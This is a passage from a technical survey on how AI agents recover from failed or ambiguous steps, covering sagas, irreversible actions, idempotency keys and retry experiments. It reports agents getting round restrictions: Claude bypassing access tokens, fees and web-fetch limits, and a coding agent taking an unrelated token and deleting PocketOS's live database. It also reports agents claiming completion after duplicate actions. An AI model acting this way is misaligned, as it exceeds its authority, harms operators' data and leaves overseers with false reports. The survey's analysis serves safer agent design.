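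This ordering fails when a workflow has two irreversible steps. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, the job is left half done and nobody can undo it. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that software above the tools cannot prevent this, and that the problem would go away only if the services themselves could prepare an action and confirm it later. An irreversible step may also have to come early, as when the agent must email a colleague and wait for an answer. At best, the agent can then word the email as provisional.

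Compensations can fail too, for example because the hotel's website is down or the deadline for free cancellation has passed. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes a rollback procedure that stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. In the trip above, if the system could not cancel the Berlin hotel, the flight would stay booked as well. The traveller may want to keep the flight, since they must pay for the room anyway, but that should be their decision.

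A sensible procedure is to retry the failed compensation a few times, run any others that do not depend on it, and then stop and ask a human. The human needs to know what remains booked, what it costs and when the next cancellation deadline falls. SagaLLM stores confirmation numbers and cancellation policies as it goes, so another agent can undo the bookings if the original one is gone. Atomix records separately which effects it cancelled, which it could not cancel, and which irreversible ones had already happened.

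### Four systems that undo or hold back an agent's work

| System | Mechanism | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng | Language models plan the work, check it and work out what to undo | Book three flights, with the third certain to fail (run by Perera and colleagues) | Left nothing behind in 1 of 3 runs |
| RAC, by Perera and colleagues | Ordinary code logs every call and undoes calls in reverse | The same three flights | Left nothing behind in 2 of 3 runs |
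| ACID-Agent, by Sun and colleagues | Keeps only work that passes a check and discards failed attempts | Data analysis benchmarks | 10.6% better than other agents |
| Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues | Holds irreversible calls back until the rest has succeeded | 500 emails that should not go out | None went out, against 400 with sagas |

The tests differ too much to support a ranking of the systems, but their results help with two design choices. One is whether a model or ordinary code should control undoing steps.

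SagaLLM leaves most of the recovery to models. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on planning problems such as a family dinner disrupted by a delayed flight. Without SagaLLM, Claude 3.7 responded to the delay with a new schedule that left the turkey in the oven with nobody at home, although the instructions required someone to stay. SagaLLM guards against such mistakes by storing the constraints outside the conversation and giving them to small checking agents. Undoing a step in these problems meant removing it from a schedule, which is much easier than cancelling a booking.

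In RAC, code intercepts every tool call. When one fails, the code retries if the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative, and finally undoes the completed calls. It adds a summary of the failure and these steps to the agent's context, so the agent can continue with accurate information. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, with a plain agent, and with an agent whose prompt explained how to recover. The plain agent and the agent with recovery instructions both failed all three runs of the three-flight problem.

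Code seems better than a model at undoing completed steps, mainly because a model can keep revising its plan. In one extra test without limits on tokens or planning attempts, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real hotels, each compensation could have incurred a fee. The evidence for RAC is thin. Perera and colleagues ran each problem only three times, and when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC and every other approach failed all three runs of the three-flight problem. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so their version may not perform as its designers intended.

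Success rates can also hide whether the agent finished the task. On a set of telecom support tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%, but the benchmark counts a handover to a human as a success if the agent leaves no side effects. SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks itself, while RAC completed 99%. A company that wants the work done will prefer RAC here, though either could suit one that mainly wants to avoid side effects.

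When RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it by default treats the tool as having no side effects. This works for a web search but is dangerous for sending an email, which has no compensation because it can't be undone. Perera and colleagues acknowledge the simplification. A safer default would treat any unknown tool as irreversible until someone has classified it.

The other design choice is whether to let an effect happen and undo it later, or to hold it back. Sun and colleagues hold back as much as they can. Their agent analyses data in cycles of exploring, executing and checking, and only results that pass the check enter the permanent workspace. Part of the check measures how confident the model is in its code with and without the evidence it has gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may not be based on it, and the system may try again. The 10.6% gain is in task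 performance, so it is little evidence of how well the system cleans up after a failure. Discarding a bad draft is also easy when the draft is a file that only the agent has seen.

Atomix extends the idea to actions in the outside world. It carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It holds irreversible actions at an adapter, a small piece of code in front of the tool, and reports them to the agent as queued. Atomix releases them only when the rest of the transaction has succeeded and no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.

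Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with workflows that were bound to fail and so should never have sent their email. Sagas sent 400 of 500 emails, because a saga acts first and compensates later. Checkpoint and replay sent 200, because retried calls sent mail again. Atomix sent none, and it still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of workflows that succeeded. When the researchers deliberately put email in the wrong class, 300 of 500 went out, so the protection depends on developers labeling their tools correctly.

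Atomix holds back irreversible actions, but it finished only slightly more tasks than checkpoint and replay. With a 30% chance of a fault on every call, far above a normal rate, Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer service tasks cleanly and checkpoint and replay completed 16. None of the other methods completed more than two. Mohammadi and colleagues built all the rival methods themselves, inside their own test software.

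An agent that learns its email is queued may tell the user that it has sent the email, and the transaction may then fail. The harness should make the agent wait for the final outcome before it reports anything.

### When a blocked agent looks for another route

A conventional program usually stops when it meets an obstacle its programmer did not foresee. An agent can look for another way to reach the goal, which is often useful, as when a flight is full and the traveller wants another. During recovery, RAC asks a model for an alternative before it undoes anything. Its published procedure has no separate step to check whether the user would approve of the alternative.

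The same habit causes harm when the obstacle is there on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's cases into four groups, two of which are clearly detours of this kind. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some cases in the report involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it responded by cutting web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

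A third group of cases, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, can occur without an obstacle. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a false tip Claude submitted about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and nothing had blocked it. Keeping the test off live websites would have prevented the tip, but better handling of failed steps would not have.

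An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how much damage an agent can do when it works around a failed step. In late April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent's credentials did not match. Without asking, it took an access token from a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live customer data and the recent backups. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, said the deletion took nine seconds, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

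The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. It also advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent's own account.

By the four questions, the incident is relevant to alignment. The agent had no authority to delete live data, because its task was a routine one in a test environment. The token made the deletion technically possible, but PocketOS had not realised that it gave that access, and access alone does not give an agent permission. PocketOS was eventually able to undo the deletion, but the agent had no good reason to expect that, since the same call removed the backups. The overseers did get an account, because the agent admitted the deletion when Crane asked, but its explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, like that of the agent that deleted the syllabus.

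The agent's own choice clearly contributed, since another agent could have reported the mismatch and waited. On Christiano's narrow definition, this might still be a well-meant mistake, although the stakes clearly justified the small annoyance of asking. Rerunning the same mismatch with several models, and with the volume labelled as live, would help to distinguish not knowing the volume was live from a disposition to proceed despite a mismatch.

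Leveson would rightly look for causes beyond the agent. The token could do far more than the company knew, the backups shared a volume with the data they protected, and a single call could delete both. Any of these flaws would also have been dangerous with a tired employee doing the work. Fixing them would protect PocketOS from the next agent, whatever its dispositions.

The cases in Anthropic's report are less clear. Anthropic describes the detours as unintended, so they lacked authority, and the model chose to work around a restriction. A model's operator cannot unsee data, though the harm seems to have been small. Whether the agents reported truthfully at the time would depend on what they wrote in each run. Even without knowing that, the cases are relevant to alignment because the effect was unauthorised and the agent helped cause it.

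A harness can handle failures better by separating faults from restrictions than by having the agent escalate everything. At a 1% failure rate per step, escalating every failure would interrupt someone in about a quarter of thirty-step runs, and people who get that many questions tend to approve them without reading. A full flight or an overloaded server is a fault, so the agent may retry or pick an alternative from a list the principal has approved. A missing permission, a fee or a limit on a tool is a restriction that somebody probably set for a reason, so the agent should escalate. Errors that could be either, like a credential mismatch, should count as restrictions, because an unnecessary question takes only a few minutes.

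The harness should enforce this rule rather than rely on the agent to follow it. It can give each task credentials that work only for that task, keep other keys out of the files the agent can read, and require a human to confirm the deletion of live data. Benchmarks should also check for violations, because one that scores only whether an agent completed its task after a fault will count a run that got around a restriction as a successful recovery. To catch such runs, a benchmark needs some tasks in which the agent should stop when it meets an obstacle, and it has to mark the agent down for finishing them.

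## Deciding whether to retry an action whose outcome is unknown

An agent that has to undo or resume a half-finished workflow needs to know which steps took effect, but it can't tell from a timeout whether a step did. After a charge times out, giving up may mean the customer never pays, and retrying may charge them twice. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* points out that a client can fairly easily perform an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by sending requests until it gets a confirmation. Performing it exactly once, as someone paying an invoice wants, is harder.

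The usual advice is to check whether a write took effect before retrying it. Engineers call this query a read-back. It shows whether a retry is needed if the network lost the request or the reply, but not if the request is still on its way.

### A check that comes too early

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $200 and doesn't include an idempotency key. The request waits in the queue of an overloaded server.

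| Time | Event | Charges on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the charge | 0 |
| 30 s | The agent gets a timeout | 0 |
| 35 s | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds none | 0 |
| 40 s | The agent sends the charge again, and another server carries it out | 1 |
| 90 s | The original request leaves the queue and takes effect | 2 |

The list at 35 seconds was accurate, since no charge existed yet. But the agent needed to know whether one would appear later, which a list of past charges cannot show. A request that takes effect after the caller has timed out and moved on is called a late commit.

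A check at 95 seconds would have found the charge, but at 35 seconds the agent could not determine whether another minute would be enough, or whether a charge would appear at all.

### Why checking alone is not enough

Li proves that even careful checking cannot settle whether to retry unless there is a known limit on the delay. The proof concerns a write that has no key and is not idempotent, so every request that gets through has its own effect. It compares two cases that look the same to the agent after a timeout, one in which the original request never runs and one in which it runs after a delay of δ. Reads may lag behind writes by up to λ.

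Suppose a policy decides what to do only from what it observes, and that it always gets the task done within a time T after the timeout if the original action never runs.

1. If the original never runs, the policy can complete the task only by sending the request again. It must do so by time T.
2. If the original runs late, no read can show its effect before it happens. When δ is longer than T + λ, every read up to time T gives the same answer in both worlds.
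3. The policy therefore has the same information in both worlds, and it sends the request again in both.
4. In the second world the original then takes effect as well, so the action happens twice.

For example, if a policy always finishes within ten minutes and reads lag by two, it will duplicate any request that runs more than twelve minutes after the timeout. Waiting longer raises that threshold but doesn't remove it. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. A policy that retries half the time produces a duplicate half the time if the original request eventually runs, and leaves the work undone half the time if it never runs.

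If the service documents a limit on how long a request can stay in flight, the agent can wait for that limit plus the read lag and then check. If the service accepts idempotency keys, the agent can send the original request and the retry with the same key, so that the service can recognise them as one. Otherwise the agent has to either escalate to a person or report the outcome as uncertain. That person needs access to the service's own records of pending requests, because someone who sees only the same list of charges knows no more than the agent did.

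### How Li tested it

Li's simulated services form a test environment called Limbo. Agents work through twelve kinds of task in it, such as announcing a software release on two social networks, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. Each instruction ends by asking that every action happen exactly once. A virtual clock lets agents wait without using real time. Agents can also ask a simulated human operator, who looks up the truth and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent reports a status and lists any operations whose outcome it is unsure of.

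In each faulty run, Limbo attaches one of twelve faults to a chosen write.

| What the agent sees | What happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The request never ran |
| Timeout | It ran, but the reply was lost |
| Timeout | It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
| Timeout | It ran between 40 seconds and 2 hours later |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | The request never ran |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | It ran anyway |
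| Timeout on a batch of rows | The first half of the batch went in |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and it ran twice |
| Temporary refusal, rate limit, lasting outage or renamed field (four faults) | The request never ran, and the error makes that clear |

The second-to-last row is a redelivery. It is the hardest fault to respond to because the agent sees no error.

A ledger records every effect, and the grader compares it with the task. A run counts as an exactly-once success if every required effect happened, none happened more often than it should have, and the agent damaged no other records. Refunding a duplicate charge does not cancel it, because the customer was still charged twice.

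Li ran nine models from five providers in a minimal agent loop, and also ran some of them in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI). The study covers 25,930 graded runs and used the same worlds for every model.

The services are simulated, and the longest task has only about ten writes. Every run reached its model through the same gateway, mostly with default settings. The results show how agents respond to each fault, but not how often a business would see duplicates. Li registered the main hypotheses in advance. The tests of waiting, using keys on every write and removing the "exactly once" sentence came later and are exploratory.

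### Which faults careful agents can handle

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model duplicated an effect. The first column covers faults where an immediate read-back can show what took effect: lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches.

| Model | A read-back can settle it | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
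| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |

A ninth model, GPT-4.1, did worse on every fault, but it completed only 87% of the planned runs, so Li left it out of the averages.

The first six models, which Li counts as frontier models, duplicated an effect in only 0.5% of runs where a request timed out because the reply was lost, since they nearly always checked before retrying. They duplicated an effect in 8% of runs where the write succeeded but the service returned a server error. For the two weaker models, the figures were 18% and 47%. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini got a server error after sending an email, immediately sent it again and reported the task as complete, so the recipients got two copies.

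Even with this care, the agents completed the task in 99% of the runs in which the request had never executed.

Checking was much less useful in runs with late commits. The frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of those runs, usually by doing what the agent in the $200 example did. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still produced a duplicate, nearly all of them with services whose reads lag. Li found that they had waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error message instead of from the unknown moment the original took effect. Suppose an email goes out at 90 seconds and the search of the Sent folder lags by 120 seconds, so the email becomes visible at 210 seconds. An agent that times out at 30 seconds and waits 120 seconds will search at 150 seconds, find nothing and send a second email.

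Agents that never resent the request did much better, with a duplicate in about 1% of 84 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest late-commit rate, and in one published run it escalated after a post to LinkedIn timed out. Claude Opus 5.5 met the same fault in the same task, checked LinkedIn, found no post and published again, but the original post appeared later.

Agents were also less likely to duplicate a write when they had no way to check it. Faults that could cause a duplicate did so in 13% of runs on the one social network that offers no list of posts, compared with 28% for unkeyed writes with an up-to-date read path and 31% for those with a lagging one. When frontier agents could not check, they escalated in 87% of runs and the operator told them what had happened, whereas when they could check, they trusted a result that could not show a request still in flight. This finding rests on a single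 service and an operator who always answers truthfully, so it does not justify removing read paths. Documenting the lag did seem to help, since duplicates rose from 22% to 34% when Li removed that documentation from the tool descriptions.

Redelivery affected all the models about equally. The agent sends one request, the network delivers it twice, and the service reports success, so the agent never has to decide whether to retry. The second delivery is harmless only if the operation is idempotent or the request already carried an idempotency key.

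Li estimated that, on faults that a read-back can settle, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the tool contract for 30%. On late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The production harnesses had little effect, with duplicate rates between 27% and 30%, against 26% for the minimal loop. A company that sees duplicates after late commits would therefore gain little from changing harnesses, and would probably gain more from a better contract than from a better model.

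Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) studied the same ambiguity in 81 kinds of software engineering task. Sun compared pairs of identical timeouts in which the action had happened in only one of each pair, a method that Li adopted. According to Li, Sun's five models retried blindly about half the time when they had neither a status query nor a stable key. Li's frontier models did so far less often, but most of Li's services offered some way to check, and Li's instructions asked for exactly one action. Sun's study also leaves out late commits and lagging reads. It shows that agents need a way to find out what happened, though Li found that checking can still mislead them.

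### Retries the agent never sees

Li tested how automatic retries in client libraries affect agents by adding a similar layer below the model. The layer repeated requests up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate limits. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The retries also removed most of the difference between models. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 51% and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash from 59% to 48%, because the duplicate happened before either model had anything to check.

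Most of these requests use HTTP, whose rules have long restricted automatic retries. A draft by Nottingham quotes the version then in force, which forbids a client to repeat a non-idempotent request automatically unless the client can tell that the repeat is harmless or that the original was never applied. Nottingham also observed that some clients and intermediaries retry anyway. In *retrying of non-idempotent methods*, F7502 (2024) reported to the maintainers of the HTTP library resty that the library had repeated a POST request, the kind that typically creates something, and caused problems in the reporter's system.

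Automatic retries are safe if every copy of the request carries the same idempotency key. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes a payment library that works this way. For services that don't accept these keys, developers have to turn automatic retries off. AWS warns that "at most once" in its workflow code applies to each attempt, not to the whole workflow, so developers must also disable retries for any step that must not run twice.

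*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested a harness that repeated any failed call up to three times. Its main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on twelve workflows in which the reply to a successful write was lost. The agents completed about 84% of the tasks without this fault. When replies were lost, the harness caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching a key to every write lowered the rate only to 45%, because just three of the twelve workflows used services that supported keys. Those three had no duplicates. Since the harness retried automatically, these figures reflect the retry policy more than the models.

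A harness can instead check whether the action took effect before retrying it. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that does this and tested it with Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks. On the task of activating a customer's account, with frequent faults, duplicates fell from 72% of runs to 20%. The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the prompt told the agent without the wrapper to retry without checking. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well (duplicates in 20% of runs) as one that checked and then retried (28%), so most of the benefit seems to come from checking. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper cannot help when the check returns outdated information.

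### Waiting compared with keys

Li also measured how well an agent can do by waiting. A layer in the harness intercepted each repeated request, waited for a fixed time plus the read lag, then checked whether the original had taken effect. The table gives the share of runs that ended in exactly-once success under late commits, and the average simulated run length. The guard in the sixth row attaches keys automatically.

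| Policy | Delay always 90 s | Delay from 40 s to 2 h |
|---|---|---|
| No extra waiting | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% (3.2 min) | 42% (2.9 min) |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Keys accepted on every write | 91% (0.9 min) | 92% (0.9 min) |
| Keys on every write, plus the guard | 93% (1.5 min) | 94% (1.5 min) |

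Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known. A two-minute wait was enough in 99% of cases, slightly better than with keys. When a few delays are much longer than the rest, even an hour's wait can be too short. The original request took more than an hour to arrive in 18% of those cases, and every retry in that 18% produced a duplicate. Li chose this spread of delays, so the exact percentages would differ with other delays.

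In the original setup, only the billing service and one social network accepted idempotency keys. Li then made every non-idempotent write accept one and changed nothing else. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the faulty runs of four models. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9%, and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. The models attached keys in 98% of the runs.

The duplicates that remained came from how agents used the keys. In late-commit runs, agents repeated a request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt carried no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the service carried out both requests. A harness can prevent this by assigning the key itself and not letting the model change it.

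### A safeguard that made one model less careful

Li's guard attaches keys, checks before letting a repeated write through, and blocks repeats that it can't verify. When an outcome is unknown, the guard sends the model a message saying so and stating that it will verify before any identical retry.

The guard raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest model in this comparison, but it hurt GPT-6 Sol. In late-commit runs, the guard reduced Sol's escalation rate from 12% to 3%, and Sol nearly always checked and retried. The guard's check could not detect requests in flight either, and Sol's duplicates in these runs rose from 50% to 71%.

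Li attributes the effect to the promise of a check displacing the model's more cautious choice. The effect appeared clearly in only one model, so it may not be common. A second experiment provides some support, since Sol's success across all faults fell from 77% to 72% with the guard in both the minimal loop and Codex CLI.

A safety layer should describe its limits accurately to the model. Telling the model that "the outcome is unknown and a check may miss a pending request" gives it a reason to escalate, while telling it that "this system verifies before retrying" gives it a reason not to. A team that adds a safety layer should also compare how often the agent escalates before and after, because the layer's logs would show only that it ran its checks.

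### Reports of success after a duplicate

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs ended with at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to check the ledger. False reports of success also occur outside retries. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, found that agents often reported a case as complete when it was not.

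The 90% figure combines agents that had different information. Li's rates imply that nearly half of the duplicates came from redelivery, where the agent saw a single success message and had no sign that its report was false. Roughly two-fifths came from late commits, and the rest from faults that a read-back could have settled. The agents in these other runs had seen a timeout or an error. Even if every agent in the redelivery runs reported success without any doubts, about four in five of the others must also have reported completion, and about three in five must have listed nothing as uncertain.

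Some of the agents' reports may have been accurate at the time. When Claude Opus 5.5 finished the LinkedIn task, the original post probably had not appeared yet. But the agent knew that one attempt had timed out and that it had sent another. The report form had a place to note this kind of doubt. If the agent had written there that "the first attempt may still appear," the user would have known to check again later.

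The redelivery cases are ordinary bugs under the four questions used to classify incidents. Most of the others are relevant to alignment, because another model might well have escalated or reported its doubt. They are not necessarily deception, since an agent that has never considered late commits can sincerely believe that an empty list proves the action did not happen. On Christiano's narrow definition, this would be a mistake.

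Li also tested whether agents take more care when they can't undo an action. After an ambiguous fault, agents repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it does not show that agents are more careless with irreversible actions. There is also no sign of the extra care a principal would want.

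The most informative result for alignment may come from Li's removal of the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can settle, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. Weaker models accounted for most of the increase on the read-back faults, where their duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51%, while that of frontier models rose from 4% to 7%.

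The missing sentence doesn't explain timeouts or how to check for a duplicate, so models that checked when it was there must already have known how. Without it, they apparently did not treat avoiding duplicates as part of the job. Hardly anyone who asks for a payment wants it made twice, so agents should not need to be told to avoid duplicates. Until they reliably infer this, adding the sentence is an easy precaution, though it does almost nothing against redelivery.

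### When to retry, check, wait or escalate

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or if the evidence shows that the original action has not taken effect and no longer can. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it happens to work. The table follows their scoring for a charge that has timed out and does not appear in a read-back.

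| Agent's decision | The original never ran | It is still on its way | It ran, but the read is stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | One charge | One charge | One charge |
| Retry with no key or a new one | One charge | Two charges | Two charges |
| Leave it open and say so | No charge, reported as open | One charge, reported as open | One charge, reported as open |
| Report it as done | No charge, reported as done | One charge | One charge |

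Only the option in the first row gives the right result in every column. If no key is available, leaving the charge open at least avoids a duplicate charge and a false report. The following procedure applies this.

1. **Retry** if repeating the action is harmless. This is the case if the operation is idempotent, or if the first attempt carried a key that the service still remembers. Send the identical request with the same key.
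2. **Check** if repeating it could do harm. If the effect is there, carry on without retrying. If it is missing, look for proof that the original can no longer take effect, such as a status query that distinguishes pending requests from failed ones.
3. **Wait** if there is no such query but the service documents a limit on how long requests stay in flight. Count the limit from when the request went out, add the read lag, and check again. Retry only if the effect is still missing.
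4. **Escalate** in all other cases. Give the human the time of the request and the result of each check, list the step as uncertain in the final report, and continue only with work that does not depend on it.

In the $200 example, suppose the billing service guarantees that no request takes effect more than two minutes after it is sent. The list of charges has no lag, so the agent checks it at 120 seconds, finds the charge that went through at 90 seconds, and does not retry.

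The strict rule is sometimes too cautious, because leaving an action undone can be worse than doing it twice. Let p be the probability that the original action will never take effect, D the harm from a duplicate and O the harm from leaving the action undone. If nobody is available to ask, retrying is better when pO > (1 − p)D. Failing to send an urgent page to an on-call engineer might do a hundred times as much harm as sending it twice, so the agent should retry even if p is only 1%. If a duplicate bank transfer would do twenty times as much harm as a missing one, p would have to exceed about 95%. The agent can rarely estimate p that well. The principal should decide in advance which actions may be repeated, because an agent that approves a second payment itself is acting without authority.

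The harness should enforce the procedure, since a model's choices can depend on details that have nothing to do with the risk. When Liu and colleagues listed "retry" first among the possible actions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra chose it 17 to 27 percentage points less often. A model's answer to a single question may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in a longer task. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the action unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet in Li's longer runs it produced duplicates after 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but a reviewer should test whole runs as well as single decisions.

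These steps don't help with redelivery, because the agent sees a success message and has no reason to start them. An idempotency key protects against redelivery only if the first request includes one.

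## Making a repeated action harmless

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. In the ACM Queue article *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, Helland (2012) gives the example of sweeping a floor, which is idempotent because a second sweep still leaves a clean floor. His example of an operation that is not idempotent is withdrawing $1 billion. It becomes idempotent if the request is labelled "withdrawal XYZ" and the bank processes it only if it has not already done so. The bank can recognise the label if the request arrives again.

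An idempotency key is a label of this kind that the client attaches to a request. It protects against late commits and redelivery because it works whichever copy arrives first, and whether or not the agent knows there are two. This protection depends on how the service stores keys and how the client chooses them.

### How a service honours a key

Suppose a client sends a $200 charge with a long random string as its key. Under version 1 of Stripe's payment interface, as Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describe it, one of four things happens:

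- If the key is new, the service carries out the charge and saves its reply under the key.
- If the key has a saved reply and the parameters match, the service returns that reply without charging again.
- If the key matches but the parameters differ, for instance because the amount is now $250, the service returns an error.
- If the first request with that key is still running, the service returns a conflict error, and the client should wait and repeat the request with the same key.

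The saved replies include server errors. If the first attempt ended in an HTTP 500 error, each retry with the same key returns the same error, even though the charge may have gone through. An agent could easily conclude that the key is broken and try a new one. Stripe warns against using a new key until the client has found out what happened to the original request. In version 2 of the API, a retry instead makes the service try to finish the failed work and return an updated reply, so a harness has to account for which version it is calling.

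### Saving the key and the effect together

If a service saves the key and then crashes before charging the card, a retry finds the key and the charge never happens. If it charges the card and then crashes before saving the key, a retry charges the card again. The service can avoid both problems by saving the key and the charge in one database transaction, so that a crash leaves both or neither. Helland calls this the easiest option for an application but notes that it is often unavailable because the messages and the data are in separate systems.

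Two copies of a request can also arrive at the same time. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends a conditional write, which creates a record only if none exists, so that only one copy can claim the key.

All of the service's machines need access to the same key records, since a retry may reach a different machine from the original request. This matters more since the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets any request go to any copy of a tool server without shared storage, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Detecting duplicates still requires shared storage.

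One transaction cannot cover two companies' databases, so a tool server that charges cards through Stripe should save the key and the intended charge in its own database, then send Stripe the same key or one derived from it. If the server crashes and repeats the call, Stripe can recognise the repeat.

### What happens when keys expire

Services keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Nuvei's *Idempotency support* gives a 15-minute window for payments, and Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives 30 minutes for billing. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and has a 30-day window in version 2. Nuvei and Stripe treat a request as new if it reuses a key they have deleted.

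An agent can easily outlast these windows. It might wait overnight for someone's approval, or resume on Monday from a checkpoint saved on Friday, and then repeat a charge with the correct but expired key. Stripe advises clients to stop retrying with either the old key or a new one after 24 hours, and to look up the outcome instead. To follow that advice, the harness must store the time of the first attempt with the key.

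A short window can cause a duplicate even if the agent retries promptly. Suppose the original request takes two hours to reach the service, the longest delay in Li's tests, while a retry with the same key succeeds after one minute. If the service deletes keys after 15 minutes, it will treat the original request as a new charge. The service has to keep each key for longer than a request can take to arrive.

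### What counts as the same action

Comparing keys prevents duplicates only if the client reuses the original key for a retry and creates a new key for each new action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Dana $40 for Monday's shift and $40 for Tuesday's. Monday's payment goes through but the reply is lost, so the harness sends the payment again. Including Tuesday's payment, the service receives three identical requests to pay Dana $40, but it should make only two payments.

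| Rule for choosing the key | Monday | Monday, retried | Tuesday | Dana receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new key for each attempt | A | B | C | $120 |
| A key computed from the content | A | A | A | $40 |
| A key for each intention, fixed before the first attempt | A | A | B | $80 |

Using a new key for each attempt doesn't prevent duplicate payments. A key computed from the request's content, usually with a hash function that turns text into a short fingerprint, prevents duplicates but also blocks an intended payment on Tuesday that is identical to Monday's. The missing payment is hard to notice because the service returns Monday's success message for Tuesday's request, so the agent reports two payments when only one was made. Stripe marks such replies with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`. A harness should treat this header as an error when it appears on what should be a first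 attempt.

AWS recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. This keeps different workflows apart, but it would still merge Dana's two payments unless the request included something like the date of the shift.

Content keys can also miss a repeated action when a model writes the content. Suppose a request to send an email saying "Your order has shipped" times out, and the model, asked to try again, writes "Your order is on its way." The two texts have different hashes, so the service sends both. A conventional program would normally retry with the same text, so the hashes would match and the service would recognize the duplicate. The harness could hash only the recipient and the subject line, but it might then block a second email that the user wanted to send.

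If each intended action has its own key, the key stays the same when the model rewords the email. A service that compares parameters would reject the reworded version, which protects the recipient from a duplicate, but the model might then request a new key and send the email again. It is simpler for the harness to save the whole request with its key before the first attempt and resend it without consulting the model.

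A random key works well if the harness saves it before the first attempt. This fits both Stripe's recommendation of random keys and AWS's warning against them, because AWS is warning about keys generated at the time of the retry. An existing identifier such as an invoice number also works, as long as it always stands for one action.

The harness may still be unable to distinguish a retry from a new payment when it receives a second identical tool call. One solution is to split the payment tool in two. The model uses the first tool to register a payment and its purpose and receives a number, then passes that number to the second tool to have the harness carry out the payment. Repeating the second step is harmless. To pay Dana again, the model would have to register another payment, which the harness could compare with what the principal approved.

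*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that gives each protected operation one permanent identity before the first request goes out. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the runtime keeps it marked as unknown and does not blindly rerun the operation.

### A wrapper that puts the time in its key

Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that combines keys with a check before each retry. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits and runs a verifier that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It can retry only if the result is "false". The verifier has to check every required effect, because an invoice record may exist without its amount. It returns "unknown" when the evidence is inconclusive, for instance because a read may be stale.

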